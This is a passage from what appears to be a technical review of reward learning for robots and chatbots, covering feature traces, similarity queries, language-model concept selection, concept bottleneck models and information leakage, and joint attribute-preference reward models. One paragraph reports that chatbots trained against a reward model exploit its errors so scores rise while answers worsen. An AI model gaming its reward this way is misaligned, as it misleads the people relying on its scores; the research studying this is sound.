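Height above the table is one of the coordinates minus a constant, so it isn't surprising that a network could find it from demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the direct learner recovered a good reward for this task, and its paths were just as good. It did worse on the other two tasks, where it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but not how to balance the features.

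The evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about reward error. The difference in path quality was not significant across all three tasks combined. It became significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the one-feature task, which they did because of the first result.

### When novices teach the features

Twelve people who had never used FERL also taught features, but because of the COVID-19 pandemic they did so only in simulation, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Each person watched an instruction video, practised on one feature and saw a picture of what the robot had learned from it. They then gave ten traces for each of three other features. All twelve had a technical background and eleven were men.

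The participants' features were on average less accurate than the experts', though not significantly so, and much more accurate than random ones. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but had trouble making them with a mouse. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results.

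Bobu and colleagues then used the novices' features to learn rewards. When only one feature was missing, the reward was still clearly better than the direct learner's. When the robot built the whole reward from novice-taught features, FERL had no reliable advantage. Errors in one feature have a limited effect on the reward if the other features are exact, but a reward built from three inexact features contains the errors of all three.

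This was a hard test for FERL, because the direct learner had expert demonstrations from the real arm. But the novices taught only the concepts. Experts supplied the corrections and demonstrations from which the robot learned the weights, so the study doesn't show how well novices could teach both the concepts and the preference.

The participants also didn't have to work out what to teach. The researchers named each feature, explained it and showed a three-dimensional picture of its correct values. An owner pushing the arm at home would have a reason for doing so, but wouldn't have such a picture to work from. Bobu and colleagues say they have yet to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, and that someone may not know how to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

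### Different order, different information

FERL's advantage may come from the extra information in the traces rather than from teaching concepts first. A trace can start directly above the laptop, where no good delivery would go, so the robot learns about bad positions that the demonstrations leave out. A trace also ranks the positions along the way, whereas a demonstration only indicates that the path as a whole was good.

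Bobu and colleagues list both of these as benefits of traces, and neither depends on when the robot receives the traces. A fairer test of order would give a third learner the same traces and demonstrations together. If it did as well as FERL, the traces rather than the order would explain FERL's performance.

The tests gave FERL another advantage. The true reward was always a weighted sum of a few features, FERL assumed exactly that form, and the experts taught it exactly those features. The direct learner had to learn the form as well. Real preferences may not have this form. An owner might not mind the cup being near the laptop unless it is also high above the table, which a weighted sum of those two features can't express.

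### A direct learner that did better

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) tested FERL against a stronger direct learner. Their learner trains networks to map states to rewards, and it learns more from each human input by generating alternatives. When a person demonstrates a path, the robot generates slightly distorted copies and learns to score the original higher. It does the same with corrections, assuming the person would have chosen one of the copies if she had liked it better.

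The experiments used a real robot arm and ten simulated people. In each of the three tasks, the arm had to reach a goal while moving close to the table, avoiding passing over a laptop, or keeping a cup upright. Each reward had two features: distance to the goal and the one the task was about. Both learners received one demonstration and 19 corrections.

| Features the robot had at the start | Table | Laptop | Cup |
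|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | FERL better | FERL better |
| Only distance to the goal | Direct learner better | Direct learner better | Direct learner better |
| Neither | Direct learner better | Direct learner better | Direct learner better |

FERL therefore lost in exactly the situations it was designed for. It also had extra help. The simulated person gave it ten traces for each missing feature in addition to the 20 inputs, so with both features missing it received 40 inputs against the direct learner's 20. (The paper is not consistent about this. In discussing the results, it describes FERL as learning the missing feature from the first four interactions, which would be much less data.)

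Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. In the earlier study, the direct learner received its demonstrations in one batch. In the later one, the simulated people could see the robot's latest attempt before each correction and respond to what was still wrong. In another simulation, Mehta and Losey found that their method learned more from six corrections than from six demonstrations, which they attributed to the corrections arriving one at a time. When the robot in the later study started with no features, it also had to learn where the goal was, whereas Bobu and colleagues' planner always had its location.

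The two studies also measured different things. Mehta and Losey scored the robot's final path on the task it had been practising. Bobu and colleagues measured the reward at 10,000 positions and tested paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions, which is better evidence of how the robot would behave if someone rearranged the room. A direct learner could do well on the first test by learning one good route. The later study used simulated people, so it doesn't show whether a person would find it easier to give 19 corrections than ten traces.

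The two studies agree about features the robot already has. Mehta and Losey also simulated 500 people whose rewards combined three features. A learner that had all three did better than their own method. When they removed one feature, the learner got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as evidence about the remaining two. A complete list of concepts therefore helps a learner, and an incomplete one can make further preference data harmful. The studies don't settle whether an owner should spend her next ten minutes on traces or on corrections when a feature is missing. FERL beat a direct learner that had only demonstrations, but not one that could learn from a series of corrections.

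### Teaching by similarity

Traces require the owner to know which concept she wants to teach and to isolate it. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a less explicit method, in which a person watches three robot paths and picks the two most alike. If she pairs two paths that look quite different but both stay low and away from the laptop, her answer suggests that she notices height and distance from the laptop.

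The robot learns to turn each path into a short list of numbers, so that paths people consider similar get similar lists. For each question, it compares the distance between the two similar paths with the distance from one of them to the odd one out:

loss = the larger of 0 and (distance between similar paths − distance to odd one out + margin)

With a margin of 1, the loss is 0 when the similar paths are 1 apart and the odd one out is 3 away, so the robot has nothing to change. If those distances are swapped, the loss is 3, and training moves the similar paths closer together and the odd one farther away. The robot calculates the loss from each of the two similar paths and adds the results. After training, it keeps the lists and learns each person's reward from ordinary preference comparisons.

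One set of similarity answers can serve many people and tasks, because two owners may both notice the laptop even if one wants the cup far from it and the other wants it close by to save space. But each answer carries little information, at most about 1.6 bits with three possible answers, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two paths. The resulting numbers are also unlabeled, so an owner can't easily check whether any of them represents the laptop.

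In simulation, this method led to better rewards than learning the lists without human input or from preferences alone. With real people, the improvement was significant but much smaller. Bobu and colleagues think this is partly because the robot's paths were hard to judge on a screen. Some participants also struggled to decide which features mattered more when two paths were alike in one way and different in another. Someone who cares a lot about her laptop may call two paths similar because both avoid it, even if one is much higher. Her preferences then affect the concepts the method is supposed to learn independently of them.

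Cameras remain a problem for both traces and similarity questions because they produce far more numbers than the 27 that FERL handles reliably. Bobu describes another approach on her website. A person teaches the robot a simplified version of a concept, and the robot uses it to generate a larger set of labelled examples for learning the concept from the full input. This takes little effort from the person because the robot does most of the labelling.

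### Letting a language model suggest the concept

Language models already have words for laptops, electronic devices and hot stoves. An earlier method, language-guided abstraction, uses this. Software turns the camera image into a list of objects, a language model picks those that matter for the instruction, and the robot learns from an image in which everything else is blank. The method fails if the instruction leaves out something the person cares about. For example, "Throw away the can" doesn't mention the drill on the floor, so the model may remove the drill from the image.

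*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviour to fill this gap. The system looks for two demonstrations that differ even though the instruction and the objects picked so far are the same. It then gives GPT-4 descriptions of the two starting scenes and asks which hidden preference could explain the difference. If the person walks the robot straight over a shirt but around a drill, GPT-4 might suggest that she wants to avoid electronics. The system then asks GPT-4 which objects matter, given that preference.

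This was enough for a four-legged robot with an arm to go around a laptop, though in training it had only seen a person avoid a drill. The language model supplied the broader concept that connects the two objects. A feature trace for the drill would not have been enough, because nothing in it connects drills to laptops.

In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested their method on nine hidden preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or avoiding hot objects, with 20 demonstrations each. It tended to do better than language-guided abstraction alone, but the improvement was significant for only four of the nine. Most people share these preferences, so a language model was likely to guess them.

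Unusual preferences are harder to infer. In *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, Chen, Shah and Bobu corrected a model's placement of a single book and asked it for the five most likely preferences behind the correction. The right one, arranging the books by colour, was among the five every time but ranked fourth on average, after more common preferences such as alphabetical order by author. Once a person had picked it from the list, the model placed 75% of the books correctly, compared with 20% when it was given the correction but not asked to name a preference. For sorting laundry, where the preference was closer to common sense, the right explanation ranked first or second on average. These were small tests, with five runs per task and no robot, but in the book task the model had the concept of colour and failed to use it until a person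 selected it.

### Absent or only unselected

More recent robotics research has largely moved from traces to language. Bobu's laboratory lists papers from 2026 on learning rewards from language combined with demonstrations or physical corrections. If the robot's language model already has the concepts, the owner may only have to indicate which ones apply rather than teach them.

In the method of Hwang and colleagues, the language model selects the relevant information from the robot's raw measurements. The robot describes each moment with 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of its hand, the table, the laptop and the person. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. During training, the robot changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward network if its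 output changes. If moving the person changes the reward from 1.5 to 1.1, the penalty is 0.4. If the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty, whereas deleting the position would lose it permanently.

If the owner gives an unclear instruction, such as "Stay away", the language model compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what she was avoiding. The words and the demonstration thus help clarify each other. Hwang and colleagues report rewards up to 15% better than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data.

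However, the language model in this system only selects the relevant measurements, here the positions of the hand and the laptop. The network still has to learn from demonstrations that the distance between them matters, and how close is too close. In the terms used for the robot's faults, the concept of a laptop is present but unconnected, while the feature "too close to the laptop" is still missing.

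Chen and colleagues found a similar division when they asked GPT-4o to write a feature as computer code. For the bookshelf, it wrote a function that adds up the distances from a red book to the other red books. The function gave 119 for a correct placement and 338 for a wrong one, so it ranked them correctly. It captured the concept, but GPT-4o couldn't set the threshold that would make it negative for every acceptable placement and positive for every unacceptable one. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model might manage the code, but no model can determine one person's threshold without some evidence from her.

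When the choice is between named options instead of movements, most of the problem can be selecting which concepts matter to the user. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, had language models choose between actions such as serving water, iced tea or hot coffee. Their system talks briefly with the user and writes down rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". Nobody has to teach the model what "cold" means. With these rules, the share of choices that matched the user's preferences rose from 50% to 83% on one set of tasks, from 31% to 67% on another and from 28% to only 48% on a third. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers gave the rules to other language models, as one would expect if those models already share the concepts.

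A robot can also fail to apply a concept that its language model already has. Most of the failures that Peng and colleagues saw on their walking robot came from the software that describes the scene from camera images. It detected an object but couldn't identify it, so the language model couldn't recognise the object as electronic.

The owner of a household robot with a current language model probably doesn't need to teach it "laptop" or "electronic device" from scratch, but she may still need to show it what those words leave out. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the feature for keeping away from a person extended three times as far in front of the person as to the side. An owner could try to describe that shape in words, but moving the robot's arm a few times would give it the actual distances.

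## Training concepts and preferences in sequence or together

Feature Expansive Reward Learning learns the features before it fits their weights. A single network could instead learn both at once. The robot experiments couldn't show which order is better, because only one of the learners received feature traces. Research on image classification offers a fairer test because it compares training orders using the same labels.

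### Three ways to train one model

Suppose a radiologist uses a neural network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from the image. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts she uses, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and then predicts the grade from those concepts alone. If the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct that prediction and get a new grade.

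The idea is older than modern neural networks, but *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) showed that almost any network can be converted to use it. An engineer gives one layer as many units as there are concepts and trains each unit to match one concept. This requires concept labels for the training images, but not for new ones.

Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and the task loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

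- **Independent:** one part of the model learns to predict the concepts from the image. The other learns to predict the answer from the concept labels. Engineers connect the two parts only after training.
- **Sequential:** the first part learns in the same way, and the second part then learns from the first part's predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by reducing a combined loss.

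total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The first two schemes are forms of concept-first learning. In the third, λ sets how much weight the concept labels get. If λ is zero, the labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. If λ is extremely large, the task has almost no influence on the concepts, as in sequential training. Between these extremes, training can distort a concept if doing so improves the final prediction enough.

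### The first comparison

Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee X-rays with ten concepts rated by radiologists, and about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The results are old and the networks were small by current standards, but this remains a rare direct comparison of training orders. For the X-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, the table gives the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake.

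| Model | Error in X-ray grade | Error in X-ray concepts | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Standard, concepts as a side task | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The standard model has no concept layer, so its concept errors are those of a simple linear predictor that reads the concepts from the network's inner layers. This predictor did much worse than the bottleneck models, which suggests that a network trained only on answers doesn't always learn the concepts people use, at least not in a form that is easy to read.

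For the X-rays, sequential and joint training did equally well, and both beat the standard model. Most of that advantage seems to come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck or the order. The last model in the table also learned from the labels, and its error was close to that of the sequential and joint models even though its final prediction did not have to pass through the concepts. With the labels, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to do as well as the standard model did with all of them.

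On the bird photographs, joint training was about four percentage points more accurate than either concept-first scheme, and the models without a bottleneck were more accurate still. The 112 concepts evidently didn't capture everything in a photograph that helps identify the species.

The bottleneck models had an advantage when the background changed. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each species onto one kind of scenery for training and a different kind for testing. The standard model got 63% of the test birds wrong, compared with 48 to 50% for the three bottleneck models. A concept such as "black wings" applies to many species, so the model saw it against many backgrounds and was less likely to confuse it with any of them. Similarly, an owner who teaches "near the laptop" with the laptop in several places makes the system less likely to confuse the concept with one location. Koh and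 colleagues warn that other sets of concepts might not have this effect.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the labelled values. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When they corrected all ten, the independent model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. This is to be expected, because its second part had learned from true concept values, while those of the other two models had learned from predictions.

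Joint training could also make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The second part of the model had learned to interpret values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Corrections also helped with the birds, again most for the independent model. But Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote. A corrected value therefore describes the typical member of the species rather than the bird in the photograph, and a long list of such values nearly identifies the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that correcting the least certain values first halved the error on the same bird data after 12 corrections,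 compared with 43 in random order.

### How a concept's score can reveal the answer

The joint model may have done better on birds because its concept values carried information beyond what the concepts mean, which researchers call leakage. Most bottleneck models pass on a score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Suppose one concept is whether a handwritten digit is a 4. The network might give a 9 a score of 0.2, because a 9 looks a little like a 4, and give a 2 a score of 0.01. Both scores correctly mean "no". But if the next part of the network has to classify the digit as odd or even, it can learn that a score of 0.2 often means a 9, which is odd.

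Joint training encourages leakage because encoding any information that helps predict the answer reduces the task loss, even if that information doesn't belong to the concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed this by training X-ray models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The number meant to represent one symptom had become close to a prediction of the grade. The sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those obtained from the true concept values.

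Sequential training removes this incentive but doesn't stop leakage completely. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used a set of digits without any 4s or 5s and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the correct labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, trained to predict odd or even from the first network's scores for the two concepts, was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the first network had never been trained to tell odd from even, its scores varied with how far each image lay from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance happened to be related to whether the digit was odd or even.

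Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much, but not all, of this information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, could together capture a surprising amount about an image. Similarly, the answers in twenty questions can identify an object even if none of the questions names it.

### Measuring leakage

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, since a score of 0.2 and a score of 0.01 both count as a correct "no". Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore ask how much the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows the true ones:

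leakage = uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts − uncertainty given the true and predicted concepts

In the digit experiment, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the digit is odd. A predictor that is right 69% of the time and always 69% confident leaves about 0.89 bits, so the leakage would be about 0.11 bits.

Researchers have to estimate both uncertainties by training two classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates fell as the leakage fell in nearly all set-ups, but a few were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing models than to proving that a model has no leakage.

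*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the answer, and at each step compares how well the predicted and the true concepts predict the answer. If the predicted concepts do better, the difference counts as leakage. An ordinary bottleneck model with expert labels scored 0.41 on celebrities' faces, 0.10 on birds and 0.18 on images of simple shapes, even though it had recognised the shape concepts almost perfectly.

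Debole and colleagues also replaced the expert labels with labels from models that connect images and text. One resulting model identified the target shape almost as well as the expert-taught model (an F1 score of 0.96 compared with 0.99), but its concept accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.99. The labelling models were small, and current ones would probably do better. The result still shows that good final predictions are weak evidence of good concepts.

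### When a concept is missing

Leakage can raise accuracy most when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, in which the answer is yes if at least two are true. Someone who knows only two of the facts can be certain of the answer when those two agree, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise. The best possible accuracy from two facts is therefore 75%.

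The researchers measured performance by the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting as half. The true values of two of the three facts give 0.875. A joint model with labels for the same two facts, and no unit for the third, reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third fact in its scores for the other two. Adding a spare unit without a label didn't fix this, because the model didn't reliably use it for the missing fact.

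The same thing can happen with preferences. The owner also wants the cup kept low but has taught the robot only about the laptop. When two paths both score 0.75 for distance, she picks the lower one about 73% of the time, but a robot with a strict bottleneck can only predict a 50% chance that she will.

Joint training lets the robot work around this by slightly overestimating the lower path's distance from the laptop, which makes the concept wrong but the prediction better. The table shows the best compromise for this pair of paths if the weight on distance stays at 2 and the concept loss is the average squared error in distance.

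| Weight on the concept loss (λ) | "Distance" of the low path | "Distance" of the high path | Predicted choice of the low path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 54% |
| Concepts trained first | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

In this example, no finite λ removes the leakage entirely, because a very small distortion adds almost nothing to the concept loss and still improves the prediction a little.

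The robot with λ = 1 predicts the owner's choices better than the strict one, but it does so by wrongly giving the two paths different distances from the laptop when the distances are equal. If she notices and corrects both values to 0.75, the robot loses what it learned about height and goes back to predicting 50%. If she sells the laptop and sets the weight on distance to zero, the robot also stops keeping the cup low. The strict robot never learned about height, but its constant 50% predictions give her a chance to notice that something is missing.

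### A defence of leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that this is a mistake whenever the concepts are incomplete, as they usually are in practice. Labelling is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. When concepts are missing, a model that can use only the named ones has to be inaccurate.

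The loss in accuracy can be large. In an experiment on the bird photographs, an independently trained model with only 22 of the 112 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%, and it recognised the named concepts almost as well.

The proposal keeps the extra information but separates it from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the named concepts leave out, and if everything the model uses about a named concept is in the part that a correction changes. The coffee robot would have one value for distance from the laptop and a separate, unnamed value for height. The owner could then correct the distance without erasing what the robot had learned about height.

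Extra units alone don't guarantee this separation. Several leaky models in the experiments stopped improving when the researcher corrected their concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss + μ × task loss with all concepts corrected

The last term rewards the model for using true concept values well during training, so it gains less from storing the same information elsewhere. With a large enough μ, corrections began to help models that had not responded to them before. Even an ordinary network trained without any concept loss became correctable. Nothing in the formula directly forces the concepts into the right place, so the evidence that they end up there is experimental.

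The defence is convincing on accuracy and corrections, but less so on explanation. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the leaky and strict models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as in two runs of the strict model. However, 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The leaky model's extra 26 percentage points must come from information outside the 22 concepts, so an explanation that names only those concepts leaves out important information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a strict model with missing concepts can't fully explain its task either. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that leaked information may include misleading coincidences, on the grounds that this can happen in any neural network.

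Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on its use. A birdwatcher may be happy with one if the answer is more accurate. Someone checking whether a robot has understood her wishes needs to know how much of its behaviour the unnamed part controls. She could find out by switching that part off and comparing the robot's choices with and without it.

### Stricter concepts that inform one another

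Other researchers try to make strict bottlenecks accurate enough that leakage is unnecessary. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, November 2026) does this by exploiting the tendency of concepts to occur together. The model passes on only yes-or-no concepts, but it also learns typical combinations, such as "black all over", without labels for them.

Suppose a bird is equally likely to be a dark type or a light type. Dark birds have a black crown 90% of the time and, independently, a black throat 90% of the time. For light birds, both figures are 10%. At first, the chance of a black throat is 50%. When a user confirms that the crown is black, the chance that the bird is dark rises to 90%, and the chance of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. One correction thus improves the model's estimates of other concepts, and the calculation needs only a few multiplications.

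With all 112 concepts, Park's model identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck. After five corrections, the figures were 96.9% and 76.8%. These corrections again used labels that describe the species rather than the individual bird, so corrections from a user looking at a real photograph would probably help less. When 20% of the corrections were wrong and the models allowed for this, Park's model averaged 93.7% accuracy over the whole series of corrections, and no other model exceeded 84%.

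Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels between images and training the models again. The labels then have nothing to do with the images, so a model that depends on its concepts should do no better than chance. In a task with 100 classes, Park's model and the ordinary yes-or-no model both got 1% right, the same as guessing. A model that passes on continuous scores from an image-and-text system still got 65% right, so its answers were hardly affected when its concepts lost their meaning.

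This test would also be useful for preferences. An engineer could shuffle the owner's distance labels between deliveries, retrain the robot and see whether it still predicts her choices. If it does, its accuracy never depended on the distance labels being correct. But Park's method doesn't supply a missing concept. Some of the experiments removed up to 97% of the individual labels, but every concept kept some. If nobody has labelled height, a combination of known concepts can stand in for it only when height tends to occur with them.

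### Scoring attributes and overall preference together

Developers face a similar choice when they train chatbots. A reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers, usually learns from people's choices between two answers. People can also rate single answers for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness or wordiness. These ratings give more information than choices, but good ones are harder to collect.

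Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network on both kinds of data. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and two simple formulas read that list. One gives an overall score, and the other gives a score for each attribute. Training reduces the sum of two losses:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss on the choices + squared error on the attribute ratings

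The choices and the ratings can be about different answers. The researchers tested the network on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which a reward model should score the better answer higher. The table shows the share of pairs it got right using the average of its attribute scores. The larger data set had 400,000 choices and 240,000 answers rated by a GPT model, and the smaller one had 40,000 choices and 20,000 answers rated by people.

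| Network | Data | Trained on ratings only | Trained on ratings and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Larger | 50.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Smaller | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Larger | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Smaller | 66.0% | 79.9% |

Conversely, adding attribute ratings raised the accuracy of the Gemma network's overall score from 68.2% to 72.8% with the larger data set and from 64.2% to 71.0% with the smaller one.

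However, the jointly trained networks had more data than the ones they were compared with, so the gains show that both kinds of data are useful, but not that learning them together is better than learning the attributes first. RewardBench also tests only whether a network can pick the better answer overall. A higher result therefore shows that the attribute scores predict preferences better, but not that the "correctness" score measures correctness better. Some of the improvement could be leakage, as in the X-ray models whose single concept came to predict the whole grade.

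Another experiment gives stronger evidence for sharing one network. Chatbots trained to maximize a reward model's scores often learn to exploit its errors, so their scores rise while their answers get worse. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by scoring the answers with a separate reward model trained on much more preference data. When the questions resembled the training data, these separate scores rose and then fell for a chatbot trained on an ordinary reward model, but kept rising for one trained on the joint model. They also trained one network on choices and another on ratings, and averaged their scores. When a chatbot wrote many answers to unfamiliar questions and the reward model picked the best, this average did worse than the network trained on choices alone, because the network trained on ratings was too weak. The joint model did better than both. These results depend on how well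 the separate reward model represents people's preferences.

ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, learned attribute scores first and then learned from preferences how to weigh them. A joint model of similar size, with a similar weighting step added afterwards, matched its 90.4% on RewardBench with about 20,000 rated answers instead of 585,000. This is the closest thing to a comparison of training orders, but the two models used different data and starting networks, so the order may not explain why the joint model needed fewer rated answers.

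The joint model does not compute its overall score from the attribute scores, so if a user lowers the correctness score of a factually wrong answer, the overall score stays the same. The standard image model that learned concepts as a side task had the same limitation, and it was also the most accurate at identifying birds. A developer who wants corrections to change the reward can compute it from the weighted attribute scores instead. But if people also care about something that nobody rated, such as whether an answer is kind, that reward can reflect it only if the score for helpfulness or another named attribute implicitly includes it.

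## Asking which concepts matter while asking for preferences

Rating every answer for every attribute takes a lot of work, and many of the ratings may concern attributes that didn't affect anyone's choice. It can take less work to ask a person which of two options she prefers and then why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, call the second question a feature query. The robot already has a list of features, and the person picks the one that best explains her preference. This avoids a separate stage for teaching concepts, and the robot doesn't have to guess from choices alone which concepts matter.

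Basu and Dragan had a reason to avoid demonstrations. In an earlier study, they and other colleagues found that people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive like them, but preferred a more cautious one. Such people would demonstrate the wrong behaviour. They can recognise the right behaviour when they see it, but the robot learns little from a single comparison.

### What a named feature tells the robot

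To learn from the answer, the robot needs a rule for how likely a person is to name each feature. Basu and colleagues assume that she tends to name the one that contributes most to the difference between the two paths:

P(naming a feature) = e^(its weight × its gap) / sum of the same term for every feature

The gap is the absolute difference between the two paths in that feature. As in the test for missing features, each exponent is also multiplied by a rationality coefficient, which reflects how reliable the person is. It is 1 in the examples here.

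Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two sets of weights. In the first, distance from the laptop has a weight of 2 and lowness over the table a weight of 1. In the second, these weights are swapped. The robot shows its owner two deliveries, one of which scores 1 higher than the other on each feature. That delivery's reward is 3 higher under either set of weights, so the robot predicts that she will choose it about 95% of the time in both cases, and her choice doesn't change the probabilities of the two sets. But if she names distance as the reason, the probability of the first set rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

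The feature query is less useful when the choice itself is informative. Suppose the first delivery scores 1 higher on distance and 1 lower on lowness. Choosing it raises the probability of the first set to 0.73. If she then names distance, the robot raises the probability further, to 0.88. This second increase is hard to justify because lowness counted against the delivery she chose, which left distance as the only reason she could have given. The robot counts the same evidence twice because Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known. They chose this assumption so that a person can name the right feature even if she picks the wrong path by mistake, and they mention that one could instead allow only reasons that agree with the choice.

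The formula also works poorly for dislikes. If a feature has a large negative weight, the formula makes it the least likely reason for the person to give, even though it may be the most important one. To estimate how reliably people answer, the researchers used a version that ignores the sign of the weight, which avoids the problem.

### Choosing the next question

The robot can learn faster if it chooses its questions well. Basu and colleagues score each question by how much probability its answers would remove, on average, from the possible weights. This comes to

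score = sum over all possible answers of P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

where P(answer) is the robot's current prediction. The score is high when the answer is hard to predict, whatever the cause. If the robot asks only for a choice, the pair that trades distance against lowness scores 0.5, because the robot gives each delivery an equal chance. Two identical deliveries also score 0.5, although the owner could only answer at random.

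Expected information gain, which Basu and colleagues mention as an alternative, corrects for this:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

For the informative pair, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Because people make mistakes, it would still have 0.84 bits even if it knew the weights, so the gain is 0.16 bits. For the identical deliveries, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. The weakness of the simpler score probably mattered little in the driving experiments, where the robot drew its questions from a pool of 7,000 and every path was the best one under some plausible reward function.

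### Learning how someone wants a car to drive

The experiments used seven features, including the car's speed, its distance from other cars and its position in the lane. The researchers simulated people with 20 different sets of weights and asked them up to 40 questions. When these people never made mistakes, feature queries led the car to put more probability on the true weights and plan driving closer to what they wanted. The advantage remained when they made mistakes, but it shrank as they became worse at naming features and disappeared when they named features at random.

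Letting people say "I don't know" also helped. In one simulated case, the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions. Unexpectedly, the figure fell to 0.23 when the car accounted for this option in choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that their way of scoring questions doesn't work well with a model of when people skip.

Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new traffic scenes, they chose between a car trained on their comparisons alone and one trained on comparisons with feature queries. They picked the second car 74% of the time and rated it higher for matching what they wanted. Both methods used the same number of questions, but the second required more answers because each question had two parts. The study therefore doesn't show which method makes better use of a person's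 time.

In a small pilot study, people seemed to compare paths more consistently when they also had to name a feature. The fitted rationality coefficient was 5.65 with feature queries and 1.6 without them. If one path's reward is higher by 1, a person with a coefficient of 5.65 picks it more than 99% of the time, compared with about 83% for a coefficient of 1.6. Having to name a feature may make people look more carefully, and most participants thought it had helped them compare. But Basu and colleagues point out that with feature queries, the car also tended to choose pairs of paths that differed in only a few features, and such pairs may be easier to compare. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show everyone the same pairs and ask only half the participants to name a feature.

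### Telling people what to look at

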